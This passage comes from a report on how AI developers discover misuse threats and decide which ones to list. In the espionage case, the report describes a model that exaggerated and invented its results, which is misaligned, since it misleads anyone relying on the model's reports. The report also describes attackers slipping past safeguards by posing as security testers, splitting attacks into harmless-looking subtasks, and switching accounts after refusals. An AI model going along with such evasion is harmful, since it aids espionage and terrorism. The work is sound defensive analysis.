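Esvelt told the newspaper, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." This is too strong as a general rule, because companies also learn about misuse by watching what their customers do.

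### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, an Anthropic team that investigates real misuse noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

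Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They pretended to work for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

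Whether Anthropic had already listed this threat depends on how narrowly one reads its list. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the October 2024 version of the company's published policy on dangerous abilities. According to that summary, the policy reserves stricter safeguards for abilities such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and autonomous AI research. Espionage fits neither example, but a policy of this kind covers only the gravest abilities and was never meant to be a complete set of threat profiles.

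Other documents show that the broad idea was familiar. NIST's January 2025 draft already used a nation state looking for software vulnerabilities with a model as an example of a distinct profile. In June 2025, Anthropic had found a case in which a criminal used Claude during break-ins while people directed the work. Anthropic says it had predicted that these abilities would develop but was surprised by the speed and scale. So the type of threat, the actor and much of the harm were known. The chain of tasks was outdated because the model had moved from advising to doing most of the work.

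Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days, and notified organisations the group had targeted. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, began work on systems to detect such attacks earlier, and added the pattern to its wider safety controls and policies on cyber harm. This is the clearest case here of a developer saying that it changed its understanding of a threat as well as its protections.

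Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which named none of the victims. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter account, which had said that the model made thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, which made more work for the attackers.

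An outside expert might have found this pathway first, but she would have needed several copies of the model, software connecting them to security tools, a safe network to practise on and a few days. With only a chat window, she would have seen only that the model could give helpful advice.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

On 10 July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. Juelich had no special access to any model. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the movement's two main factions. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and said fighters consulted such tools about weapons, explosives, tactics and secrecy, and used them to review attacks afterwards.

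ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that dedicated teams of five to 20 people, rather than lone extremists, put questions to the models. Trainers linked to Islamic State began teaching one faction around 2023, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions up and received answers. When a model refused, trained users tried to work round the refusal, switched to another model or account, or asked their trainers for help.

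These are recollections by former members of the movement, and interviews can't show exactly what the models answered. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a bolder claim from the study, that several improvements together enabled complex operations that no single improvement could have. Interviews alone are weak evidence for that claim. But 27 people from two rival factions would know who had the laptops, so the interviews are much better evidence of how the group organised its use of AI.

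Most of the use dates from 2024. The companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, which may be true, but better safeguards don't show that any company has added this way of working to its threat profiles.

As with the espionage campaign, the published lists covered part of the threat. The "dangerous planning" topic in the 2024 paper by Ahmad and colleagues covers planning attacks, obtaining dangerous materials and getting round safeguards. An insurgency that uses conventional explosives falls outside policy thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, however many people it kills. The less familiar part is the actor, an organisation with its own specialists, training and rules about who may ask what. Several of the tasks are also too ordinary to appear on most lists. ASIS International mentions vehicle repair and logistics, which no filter would normally block but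 which matter a good deal to insurgents who fight on motorcycles.

Like developers, some outside experts underestimated terrorists' use of AI. In June 2025, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication", and gave editing videos and text as an example. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses. Juelich told AFP, in *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that adoption had been faster and more systematic "than we thought".

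A developer that consulted leading specialists in mid-2025 would probably have heard that propaganda was the main concern. The specialists were probably wrong because researchers study what they can see. They could see propaganda, which is meant to be public, but not a commander in a camp asking a chatbot about a broken weapon. Some of the preparation was visible online. DW reports that two researchers from Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, saw extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. But someone had to ask people who had been in the camps to learn what happened there.

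### What nobody publishes

All these accounts reached the public because someone chose to release them. Ahmad and colleagues wrote their paper at OpenAI to explain the company's outside testing, and they picked examples in which testers found something and the company acted on it. The biologists gave a newspaper their most alarming conversations and presumably left out the dull ones. Tests in which an expert finds nothing are rarely reported.

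No developer seems to publish how many sessions it holds with outside experts or how many of them produce a new misuse pathway, so readers can't tell whether an expert is likely or very unlikely to find one. Suppose, for example, that developers hold 100 sessions, five produce a new pathway, and the developers publish three of the five. A reader would see the same three successes if there had been only ten sessions.

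Secrecy also hides successes, because a responsible developer would keep quiet about a new pathway in biology but could safely describe a fault in an image generator. The two unpublished sessions in the example might be the most important ones. So the public record may make experts look more productive than they are, or it may leave out their best work, and nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

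Even when companies report a red-teaming exercise, readers often can't tell what the testers were asked to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated. Some organisations released their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers conclude that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

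To measure the effect of wording, researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had an AI attacker use them in 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Because the study used an AI attacker and measured how often attacks on a named harm succeeded, its results don't show a developer how to word a brief for a fraud investigator. They do give a reason to distrust any finding reported without its instructions, including most of those described here.

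### Would the developer's own staff have found it?

In almost all of these cases, nobody knows what the internal team would have found without help. OpenAI's engineers might have noticed the copied voice with another week of testing. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is the exception, because its researchers said they had never thought of the misuse despite decades in the field.

A direct comparison would give outside experts, members of the public and the developer's staff the same model, hours and instructions, and count the new pathways each group found. Neither of the two broad reviews discussed in this report makes that comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowds had short, fixed periods and could reach the model only through an API, while experts had fewer limits on time and computing power and sometimes received models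 without guardrails. If the experts found more, the extra access might explain it. In the 2026 study, the researchers deliberately held the testers' expertise constant.

*Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new kinds of AI evaluation, suggests that members of the public may reveal uses that experts would not consider. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that a public event brought together a wider range of perspectives than most companies' teams have. A wider range of perspectives ought to produce a wider range of findings, but nobody has counted the findings to check.

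A developer could collect some of this evidence cheaply. Before the expert arrives, two or three employees would spend the same number of hours with the same model and seal their notes. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know who wrote which notes would remove the duplicates and mark the findings that weren't already on the list. After 20 such sessions, the developer would know more about the value of outside experts than it can learn from the public record now.

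### Discovery by experts and discovery through incidents

The documented cases differ in how much they added to a list and in what might have revealed them earlier. The last column is a judgement made in hindsight.

| Case | What it added | What might have revealed it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-design software | A new profile for the company | One conversation with an arms-control specialist |
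| GPT-4 and encoded text | An ability without an actor or a harm | A security researcher with any early version |
| GPT-4o's copied voices | Evidence about an ability in a familiar profile | Longer spoken conversations during development |
| DALL-E 3 | Holes in known safeguards | More safeguard red-teaming |
| Relman's tests | Possibly a less knowledgeable actor | Little; he found it before release |
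| Espionage campaign | A new division of work between people and model | A security researcher with several agents and a practice network |
| Boko Haram | An organised actor and many ordinary tasks | Earlier interviews with former members |

Only the first row clearly describes a new profile, which was discovered by asking a question. Like the DALL-E cases, SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, found a hole in a known safeguard. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that outsiders find weak protections than that they find missing threats, partly because developers mostly ask them about protections.

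Developers can learn from incidents, but not from testing sessions, that a real offender thought the misuse worth the trouble. In the earlier example, the fraud investigator had low confidence that clerks would keep replying to a simulated friend, and one confirmed theft would settle the question. Incidents also reveal combinations that testers rarely have time to set up, such as a team with paid accounts on several platforms. There are many incidents to study. A public catalogue of hacking groups lists 37 group codes under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

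But a developer that waits for incidents learns late, and mostly about offenders who attract attention. Anthropic noticed the espionage group, which made thousands of requests, but a dishonest employee who makes one telephone call in her director's voice would probably never appear in such a report. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only what happens on its own models. Biological misuse could kill thousands of people, so developers need experts to look for threats before the first incident, even if those experts find little.

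Juelich's study doesn't fit neatly into either method. She was an outside expert, but the misuse she found had already happened, and she learned of it by interviewing people who had taken part. A developer's monitoring team could not have conducted those interviews, and a virologist using a model without safeguards would not have thought of motorcycles.

The two methods work better together. In June 2025, Anthropic found a criminal who used Claude in break-ins that people directed. It could have described the case to a few security researchers and asked what a richer group would do next. One obvious answer was to let the model direct more of the work, and Anthropic detected a group doing that three months later.

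## Deciding whether a finding belongs on the list

After a few sessions with experts, a developer may have thirty or forty leads, along with reports of real incidents. Some describe a misuse that belongs on the list of threat profiles. Others are mistaken, are already listed, or describe a misuse that the model doesn't make easier. The developer can sort most of them with five questions, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work to answer.

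### Five questions for each lead

1. Can someone else reproduce it? An employee who wasn't in the session repeats the important step with the same version of the model and the same tools. In the fraud investigator's session, the model kept 24 of 30 simulated friendships with accounts clerks consistent. If a colleague gets 19 of 30, the difference could easily be chance and the lead stands. A result that appears once in fifty tries may still matter, provided that an offender would recognise it when it came. A lead from an interview has nothing to rerun, so the developer looks for a second person who saw the same thing.

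2. Is it correct? A specialist in that step checks the model's answer without knowing how worried the first expert was. She also judges whether the offender in question could spot and repair any mistakes. In biology and chemistry she works on paper or with a harmless substitute task, and never tries the dangerous step.

3. Does it differ from an existing profile in actor, task or harm? A practical way to decide is to ask whether the developer's present tests and protections would also deal with the lead. A detector for accounts that telephone dozens of companies would miss a gang that sends friendly emails for months, so the friendships deserve their own profile.

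4. What could the actor do without the model?

5. Which other steps would still stop the actor?

The fourth question is easy to get wrong because the baseline includes other AI models. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, describes testing several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Her team found that they were quite comparable to the leading commercial models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". For the friendships with clerks, the baseline is therefore the number one fraudster could manage with a free model, perhaps several hundred, rather than the ten or so he could manage without AI.

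To answer the fifth question, the developer goes through the other steps an attack would require. Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on the way to a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and would face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Fraudsters face barriers too. For example, if a company confirms every change of bank details by calling a number it already has, a fraudster can't redirect a payment just by winning a clerk's affection.

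The model may also weaken those barriers, so the developer should check whether it weakens each one. In a podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra distinguishes between help with making a weapon and help with getting round the controls on materials, and treats new biological designs as a further risk. SecureBio's benchmark on DNA suppliers' screening, described earlier, tests for help with getting round controls. A barrier may stop some actors but not others. Guerra thinks a model's safeguards might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow down a capable state with a weapons programme.

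### Four outcomes

| Outcome | When it fits | Invented example | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New profile | The lead survives all five questions, and present tests or protections would miss it | A gang befriends hundreds of clerks by email before sending any invoice | Estimates the harm and designs a test |
| Change to an old profile | The profile exists but has the wrong actor, a missing task or an outdated baseline | The gang also uses the model to recruit people who will receive the money | Rewrites the entry and repeats the estimate |
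| Safeguard defect | The profile is accurate but the protection fails | The model copies a voice without consent if the user calls it a rehearsal | Repairs the protection and tests it again |
| Watch list | Something essential is missing, such as an actor, an ability or reliable evidence | The model can imitate a finance director on video, but the picture breaks up after a minute | Sets a date, and an event, that will reopen the question |

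One lead can point to two problems. David Relman's account of a chatbot that volunteered the next stage of an attack suggests that a safeguard is weak and that an attacker could need less knowledge than the developer assumed in the actor profile. The developer should record the two problems separately, because the engineers who repair the safeguard may close the case before anyone has corrected the profile.

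A lead that fails the first or second question also goes on the watch list, since the next model may succeed where this one produced nonsense. So does a lead where the model adds nothing to what free tools already do. That case might be reopened if a new version does the job much more cheaply or the free tool disappears.

### Calculating the harm a pathway adds

The last two questions need at least rough numerical answers. Let N be the number of attempts a year without the model, p0 the chance that each attempt succeeds without it, and h the harm from each success. The expected harm a year without the model is N·p0·h.

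With the model, the chance of success becomes p1 and there are ΔN additional attempts, so the expected harm is (N + ΔN)·p1·h. The marginal expected harm is the difference between the two:

(N + ΔN)·p1·h − N·p0·h = N(p1 − p0)h + ΔN·p1·h

The first term covers people who would have tried anyway and now succeed more often. The second covers attempts that wouldn't have happened without the model. Those attempts would otherwise have caused no harm, so the second term uses p1 without subtracting p0.

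In a hypothetical fraud with 10,000 attempts a year, each success costs $5,000. The model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and its convenience leads to 5,000 more attempts.

- Existing attempts: 10,000 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $500,000
- Additional attempts: 5,000 × 0.03 × $5,000 = $750,000
- Marginal expected harm: $1.25 million a year

Most of the added harm comes from the extra attempts, so a developer that measured only how much better each fraudster became would have missed 60% of that harm.

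In an invented example, two groups attempt a rare attack each year. The model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a successful attack does $10 billion of harm. The model doesn't tempt anyone new to try, so the second term is zero and the marginal expected harm is 2 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $20 million a year. That is sixteen times the figure for the fraud, even though the attack would do no harm in almost every year.

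The formula assumes that new offenders are as successful as experienced ones. They may well be worse. If the 5,000 additional attempts at fraud succeed only 1% of the time, the second term falls to $250,000 and the total to $750,000. The formula also keeps the harm per success constant. NIST asks developers to consider whether a model could increase the scale of an activity as well as its frequency and effectiveness, and for that the developer needs separate values, h0 without the model and h1 with it:

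(N + ΔN)·p1·h1 − N·p0·h0

If the model's fluent letters let the fraudsters demand $6,000 instead of $5,000, the original fraud example rises from $1.25 million to $1.7 million.

The model's availability also affects p1. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's new open-weight model refuses or redirects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests. But anyone can download Beam, and Guerra's team found such refusals easy to remove, so a developer in this position should estimate p1 from a safeguards-off model. The refusal rate would matter a good deal if people could reach the model only through the company's servers.

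### When the order reverses

The rare attack ranks above the fraud only because of an assumption about p1 that nobody can check directly.

| p1 for the rare attack | Marginal expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (no help from the model) | $0 |
| 0.106% | $1.2 million |
| 0.2% | $20 million |
| 0.5% | $80 million |

If the attack's success rate is 0.106%, it falls just below the fraud. Nobody could tell 0.106% from 0.2% using records of real attacks, because with two attempts a year even the higher rate implies one success every 250 years. The fraud is much easier to study because, with 10,000 attempts a year, a rise from 2% to 3% means about a hundred more victims, which banks would probably notice.

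Using the most likely value of p1 can mislead a developer. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't help the attackers at all and a 10% chance that it raises p1 to 0.5%. Her most likely value gives a marginal harm of zero, but her expected marginal harm is 10% of $80 million, or $8 million, which still exceeds the figure for the fraud. Because the formula is linear in p1, the developer can use her average estimate of p1 in it, but not her median or most likely value.

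The developer should therefore write down a low, a middle and a high value for each profile and note which assumption would change the order. If the order reverses within the plausible range, both profiles stay on the list, and the developer should spend money on investigating the uncertain assumption. The record should list deaths and injuries separately from the harm in dollars, since people who agree on the number of deaths may disagree about what dollar value to give them.

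### An alarming answer is weak evidence of help

While working for the US government, Guerra watched models answer questions about biological attacks creatively, usefully and "with a lot of confidence". This convinced her that people needed to do much more to monitor the risk. Her conclusion was reasonable, but a developer can't tell from an impressive answer how many people would succeed with it, or how many would have succeeded without it.

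Estimating p0 and p1 requires giving the same task to two groups, only one of which may use the model. Anthropic did this on a small scale in 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

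Groups of ten can show that one set of plans is better written than another, but they provide very little evidence about rare successes. If one person in twenty could complete the task, a group of ten would have a 60% chance of including nobody who can. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an older RAND experiment with 45 participants that found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. The models it used are now far out of date, and it too tested planning on paper.

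*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory on tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

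The models did seem to help people get further. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who completed the cell-growing task did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a person with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

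Applying these ratios to the rare attack gives a wide range of harm estimates, though only as an illustration, because a ratio from one laboratory task doesn't describe a whole attack. Multiplying p0 by 1.42 gives a marginal harm of $8.4 million a year. The upper end of the interval gives $32.4 million, and the lower end gives minus $5.2 million, because attackers who trusted bad advice would fail more often. The fraud's $1.25 million is well inside that range.

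The participants' chat records suggest why the models helped so little. One task required exact DNA sequences and reagents, which the models often got wrong. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to order the right ones. Two-fifths of the people with models never showed a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

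The trial has important limits. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so they didn't test whether a model could help someone obtain them. Participants practised the stages separately instead of completing one continuous project. The models date from mid-2025, and several generations have followed. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

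Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result on biology problems solved at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

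Both trials used models of about the same age, so the gap probably has more to do with the tasks. A model can fully answer a written problem, but it can't do the physical work in a laboratory. A developer writing a threat profile should therefore estimate the model's help separately for each task in the chain. It shouldn't apply the ratio of four from a planning task to laboratory work, or use the laboratory result to dismiss help with planning. In fraud and much of cybercrime, where most tasks happen on a computer, the larger effect may be the better guide, though neither trial tested those fields.

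No later randomised trial of novices in a laboratory seems to be public, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on Hong and colleagues for evidence on novices. The review also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus, but that work does not show whether a beginner could follow the guidance.

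Anthropic has run trials of written plans with newer models. *RSP Evaluations* (2026), a set of notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology exercise, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. The fall in failures is useful to a developer because the previous model is one of the tools an offender already has. Later in 2026, Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that its smaller Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

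### How well experts estimate the risk

When no trial exists, the developer has to ask people to estimate p0 and p1. The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check such estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The 77 included specialists in biosecurity and virology, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields.

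| Group | Median forecast without models | Median forecast with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their main error was in the baseline. But marginal risk depends heavily on the difference between the two columns, which the virologists estimated about as well as the superforecasters did (ten percentage points, compared with the superforecasters' eight). The groups were small, and the differences between them may be partly chance. Still, a developer has a reason to ask someone else, such as a teacher who supervises new laboratory staff, to estimate p0, and to have the virologist judge only which steps the model changes.

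Estimates of the risk of a whole catastrophe are much harder to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That rise of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, so a developer that believed the estimate would have to put the profile near the top of its list.

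Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' estimates then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked their panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%. The panels and definitions differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it suggests that people can give a high estimate for a hypothetical and not adopt it when the hypothetical comes true.

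The median also doesn't show how little the panel agreed. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. After learning that the models had helped far less than expected, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Developers can learn more from how the estimates in these studies change with the assumptions than from any single figure. In the Institute's study, the median expert estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented people from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may agree on which barrier matters most, and that is often enough to decide what to protect.

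### Adding a profile on weak evidence

Strong evidence may take longer to collect than the developer has. METR (2026), written by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, which covered only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. Trials of expert teams would be harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define.

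METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because recent filters for dangerous biology probably took months to develop. The argument is even stronger for threat profiles, which take far less work to produce than safeguards.

Weak evidence should be enough to add the profile when the possible harm is very large and the first clear proof might be the harm itself. The case is even stronger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. METR accepts a few months between trials only because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls.

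When a finding describes an ordinary fraud and the evidence for it is weak, the watch list is usually enough. Real cases would appear within weeks, each causing limited harm, and the developer could respond to them.

Anthropic has acted on this kind of uncertainty about a whole model. Its *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with biological weapons to require stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it released the model with them without waiting for proof that they were needed.

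Adding profiles this freely could fill the list with speculation. Every entry takes time from people who could be working on a fraud that is already happening, and protections against imagined threats can make a model refuse legitimate scientific questions. As a rough calculation, suppose that an entry costs $200,000 a year in staff time and testing, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the pathway is real. If it is real, it adds $20 million of expected harm a year, and a protection would prevent half of that. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $500,000 a year, so the entry is worth having. At a 1% chance, the benefit falls to $100,000, which is less than the entry costs, so the lead belongs on the watch list.

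A profile added on weak evidence should be labeled as such, with a review date and the result that would remove it. For the profile on friendships with accounts clerks, that result might come from a trial in which a few hundred clerks, who have agreed to take part in a study of workplace email, receive messages from either the model or a person. If hardly any of them keep replying to the model, the developer can remove the profile and tell the fraud investigator why.

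## Judging whether the list covers the most significant expected harms

Sorting its leads gives a developer a more accurate list of threat profiles, but doesn't tell it how much danger lies outside the list. Coverage is the share of total expected harm from misuse that falls under profiles already on the list. If H is the marginal expected harm of one misuse, calculated as described earlier, then:

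coverage = (sum of H over the misuses on the list) ÷ (sum of H over all misuses)

Suppose the expected harm from all misuses of a model totals 100 units. A list of fifty small frauds that account for 20 units covers 20% of the harm, while a list of five profiles that account for 80 units covers 80%. The developer should count the harm that would occur without its own protections, because otherwise protecting against the listed misuses will make the list look worse. If protections cut the harm from those five profiles from 80 units to 20 and left the 20 unlisted units unchanged, coverage would seem to fall from 80% to 50%, even though the list hadn't changed.

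Nobody can measure the total expected harm from misuse, because it includes misuses that no one has thought of, so a developer can't calculate how much of that harm its list covers. It can only argue that coverage is high and let other people challenge the argument. NIST's 2025 draft asks developers to document this judgement but sets no standard for adequate coverage.

Developers' public safety policies offer little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and their policies focused on categories fixed in advance, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber-attacks. The scores cover only published commitments, so a developer may be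 doing more in private.

A developer can argue that its list covers the most significant expected harms by pointing to how it built the list, how much effort people put into finding gaps, or how well an earlier list covered later incidents.

### Building the list from a grid

To argue from construction, the developer lists the actors it can think of, the tasks a misuse might involve, the model's abilities and the harms that could follow, then combines them into a grid. Six actors, eight tasks, five abilities and six harms make 1,440 cells. The cards described earlier sampled a similar grid at random to give an expert ideas, but to support a claim about coverage, the developer has to go through every cell and either name a profile or explain why there isn't one. One explanation can often cover hundreds of cells. For example, a model that produces only text can't copy a voice, whoever is using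 it.

Here is an invented corner of the grid for a voice model:

| Actor | Imitate a voice the victim knows | Keep someone's trust for months | Find a person's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Profile: invoice fraud | Profile: friendships with clerks | Empty: existing tools do this as well |
| Dishonest employee | Profile: false approval | Empty: colleagues already trust her | Empty: she can use the staff directory |
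| Former partner | Empty: no money to gain | Empty: the victim would recognise him | Empty: he knows where she lives |

Because the reasons are in writing, someone who knows the field can reject them. An advocate from a women's refuge would probably reject every reason in the bottom row. A former partner may want control rather than money, he can pose as a stranger online, and he doesn't know the address of a woman who has moved to get away from him. The developer considered this actor and still missed the threat, but the advocate could see from the grid where the reasoning went wrong.

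The grid is much worse at revealing a missing heading. If the developer had never thought of former partners, the table would have two rows, with a profile or a plausible reason in every cell, and would look complete. In the full grid, leaving out one actor removes 240 of the 1,440 cells and leaves no blanks to show the gap. Broad headings cause a similar problem, for example when "fraudster" covers both the criminal group and the employee.

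### Checking the headings against NIST's appendices

The best way to find a missing heading is to compare the grid with lists that others made for other purposes. Two appendices in NIST's January 2025 draft work well for this.

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes four kinds of actor: states, organised violent groups with some funding, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone people or small groups with little expertise. Its three example scenarios involve a known agent that spreads between people, a known agent that doesn't, and a new or enhanced agent. It also sorts the relevant tasks into seven categories, from bringing scientific knowledge together to getting round biosecurity controls. This gives 84 combinations of actor, scenario and task category, few enough for a small group of specialists to discuss in a day or two.

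The appendix also describes barriers that a developer might leave off its grid. Technical barriers, such as laboratory skill, and operational ones, such as obtaining equipment, are fairly obvious. But NIST adds motivational barriers, which include not having thought of an attack and believing that it would be too difficult. If a developer's list of tasks starts with "learn how to do it", it leaves out people who would never have considered an attack until a model made one seem manageable.

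None of NIST's three example scenarios mentions farming, although NIST's discussion of severity includes harm to animals and plants, and some of the transcripts that biologists gave the New York Times were about such harm. NIST says its examples aren't exhaustive, so the omission is a reason to read the whole appendix rather than copy its headings.

The cyber appendix groups actors by motive and sophistication, and includes some that developers could easily forget, such as people who break into systems only to sell the access to others. For each group, a developer can ask whether the model would help existing attackers attack more often (automation), help them succeed more often (attainment), or let new people take part (accessibility). NIST also recommends studying past attacks. Several of the costliest were worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, so a developer who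 leaves worms off a cyber list should have a good explanation.

NIST's most useful suggestion for a grid is to use economic models of cybercrime, which can identify targets that are too unrewarding for skilled criminals to attack by hand but would become worthwhile if a model automated most of the attack. A developer may have left the cell for such a target empty for a sound reason that no longer holds once a new model arrives. Developers therefore need to recheck any reason that amounts to "not worth an offender's time" for each model.

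### Borrowing from hazard analysis

Engineers have methods for finding out how a system could cause harm, and a developer can apply them to the tasks in a profile.

| Method | What people do | What it might add to the invoice-fraud profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | Put the offender's goal at the top, split it into alternative routes, and split each route into the steps it needs | A route that avoids persuading the clerk: the offender changes the supplier's bank details on file |
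| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Apply guide words such as "more", "early" and "reverse" to each step | "Reverse": the clerk contacts the offender, because she found a false helpline number |
| STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) | Draw who controls what, then ask when each control could be missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon | The bank's check works as designed but takes place after the money has gone |

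An attack tree is the easiest to learn and suits a developer that knows which harm it fears. HAZOP starts from an existing chain of tasks, so it is good at finding variations on that chain. STPA takes longer, but it can reveal harms that occur even when every person and program does what it is supposed to do.

These methods work best on a system with a known design. An engineer at a chemical plant can list every pipe and ask what happens if each one bursts, but nobody can make a comparable list of everything people will do with a general-purpose model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that a model's abilities may differ greatly from a person's. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that people miss. A developer can't list an ability it hasn't thought of, so even if it builds its grid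 carefully, it also needs people who aren't working from the grid to look for gaps.

### Estimating what two panels missed

A developer can use the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many profiles both missed. Suppose panel A finds 14 profiles and panel B finds 12, with 8 in common. Together they found 14 + 12 − 8 = 18 distinct profiles.

Let N be the unknown total. Panel B found 8 of panel A's 14 profiles, or 57%. If B was just as likely to find a profile that A had missed as one that A had found, B should have found about 57% of all the profiles too. So:

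12 / N = 8 / 14, which gives N = 14 × 12 / 8 = 21

About three profiles remain unseen. This calculation is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, a capture-recapture method from ecology. Ecologists mark some fish, release them and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Since the 1990s, software engineers have used the same reasoning in inspections. Several reviewers read the same program separately, and the overlap between their lists of faults suggests how many are left.

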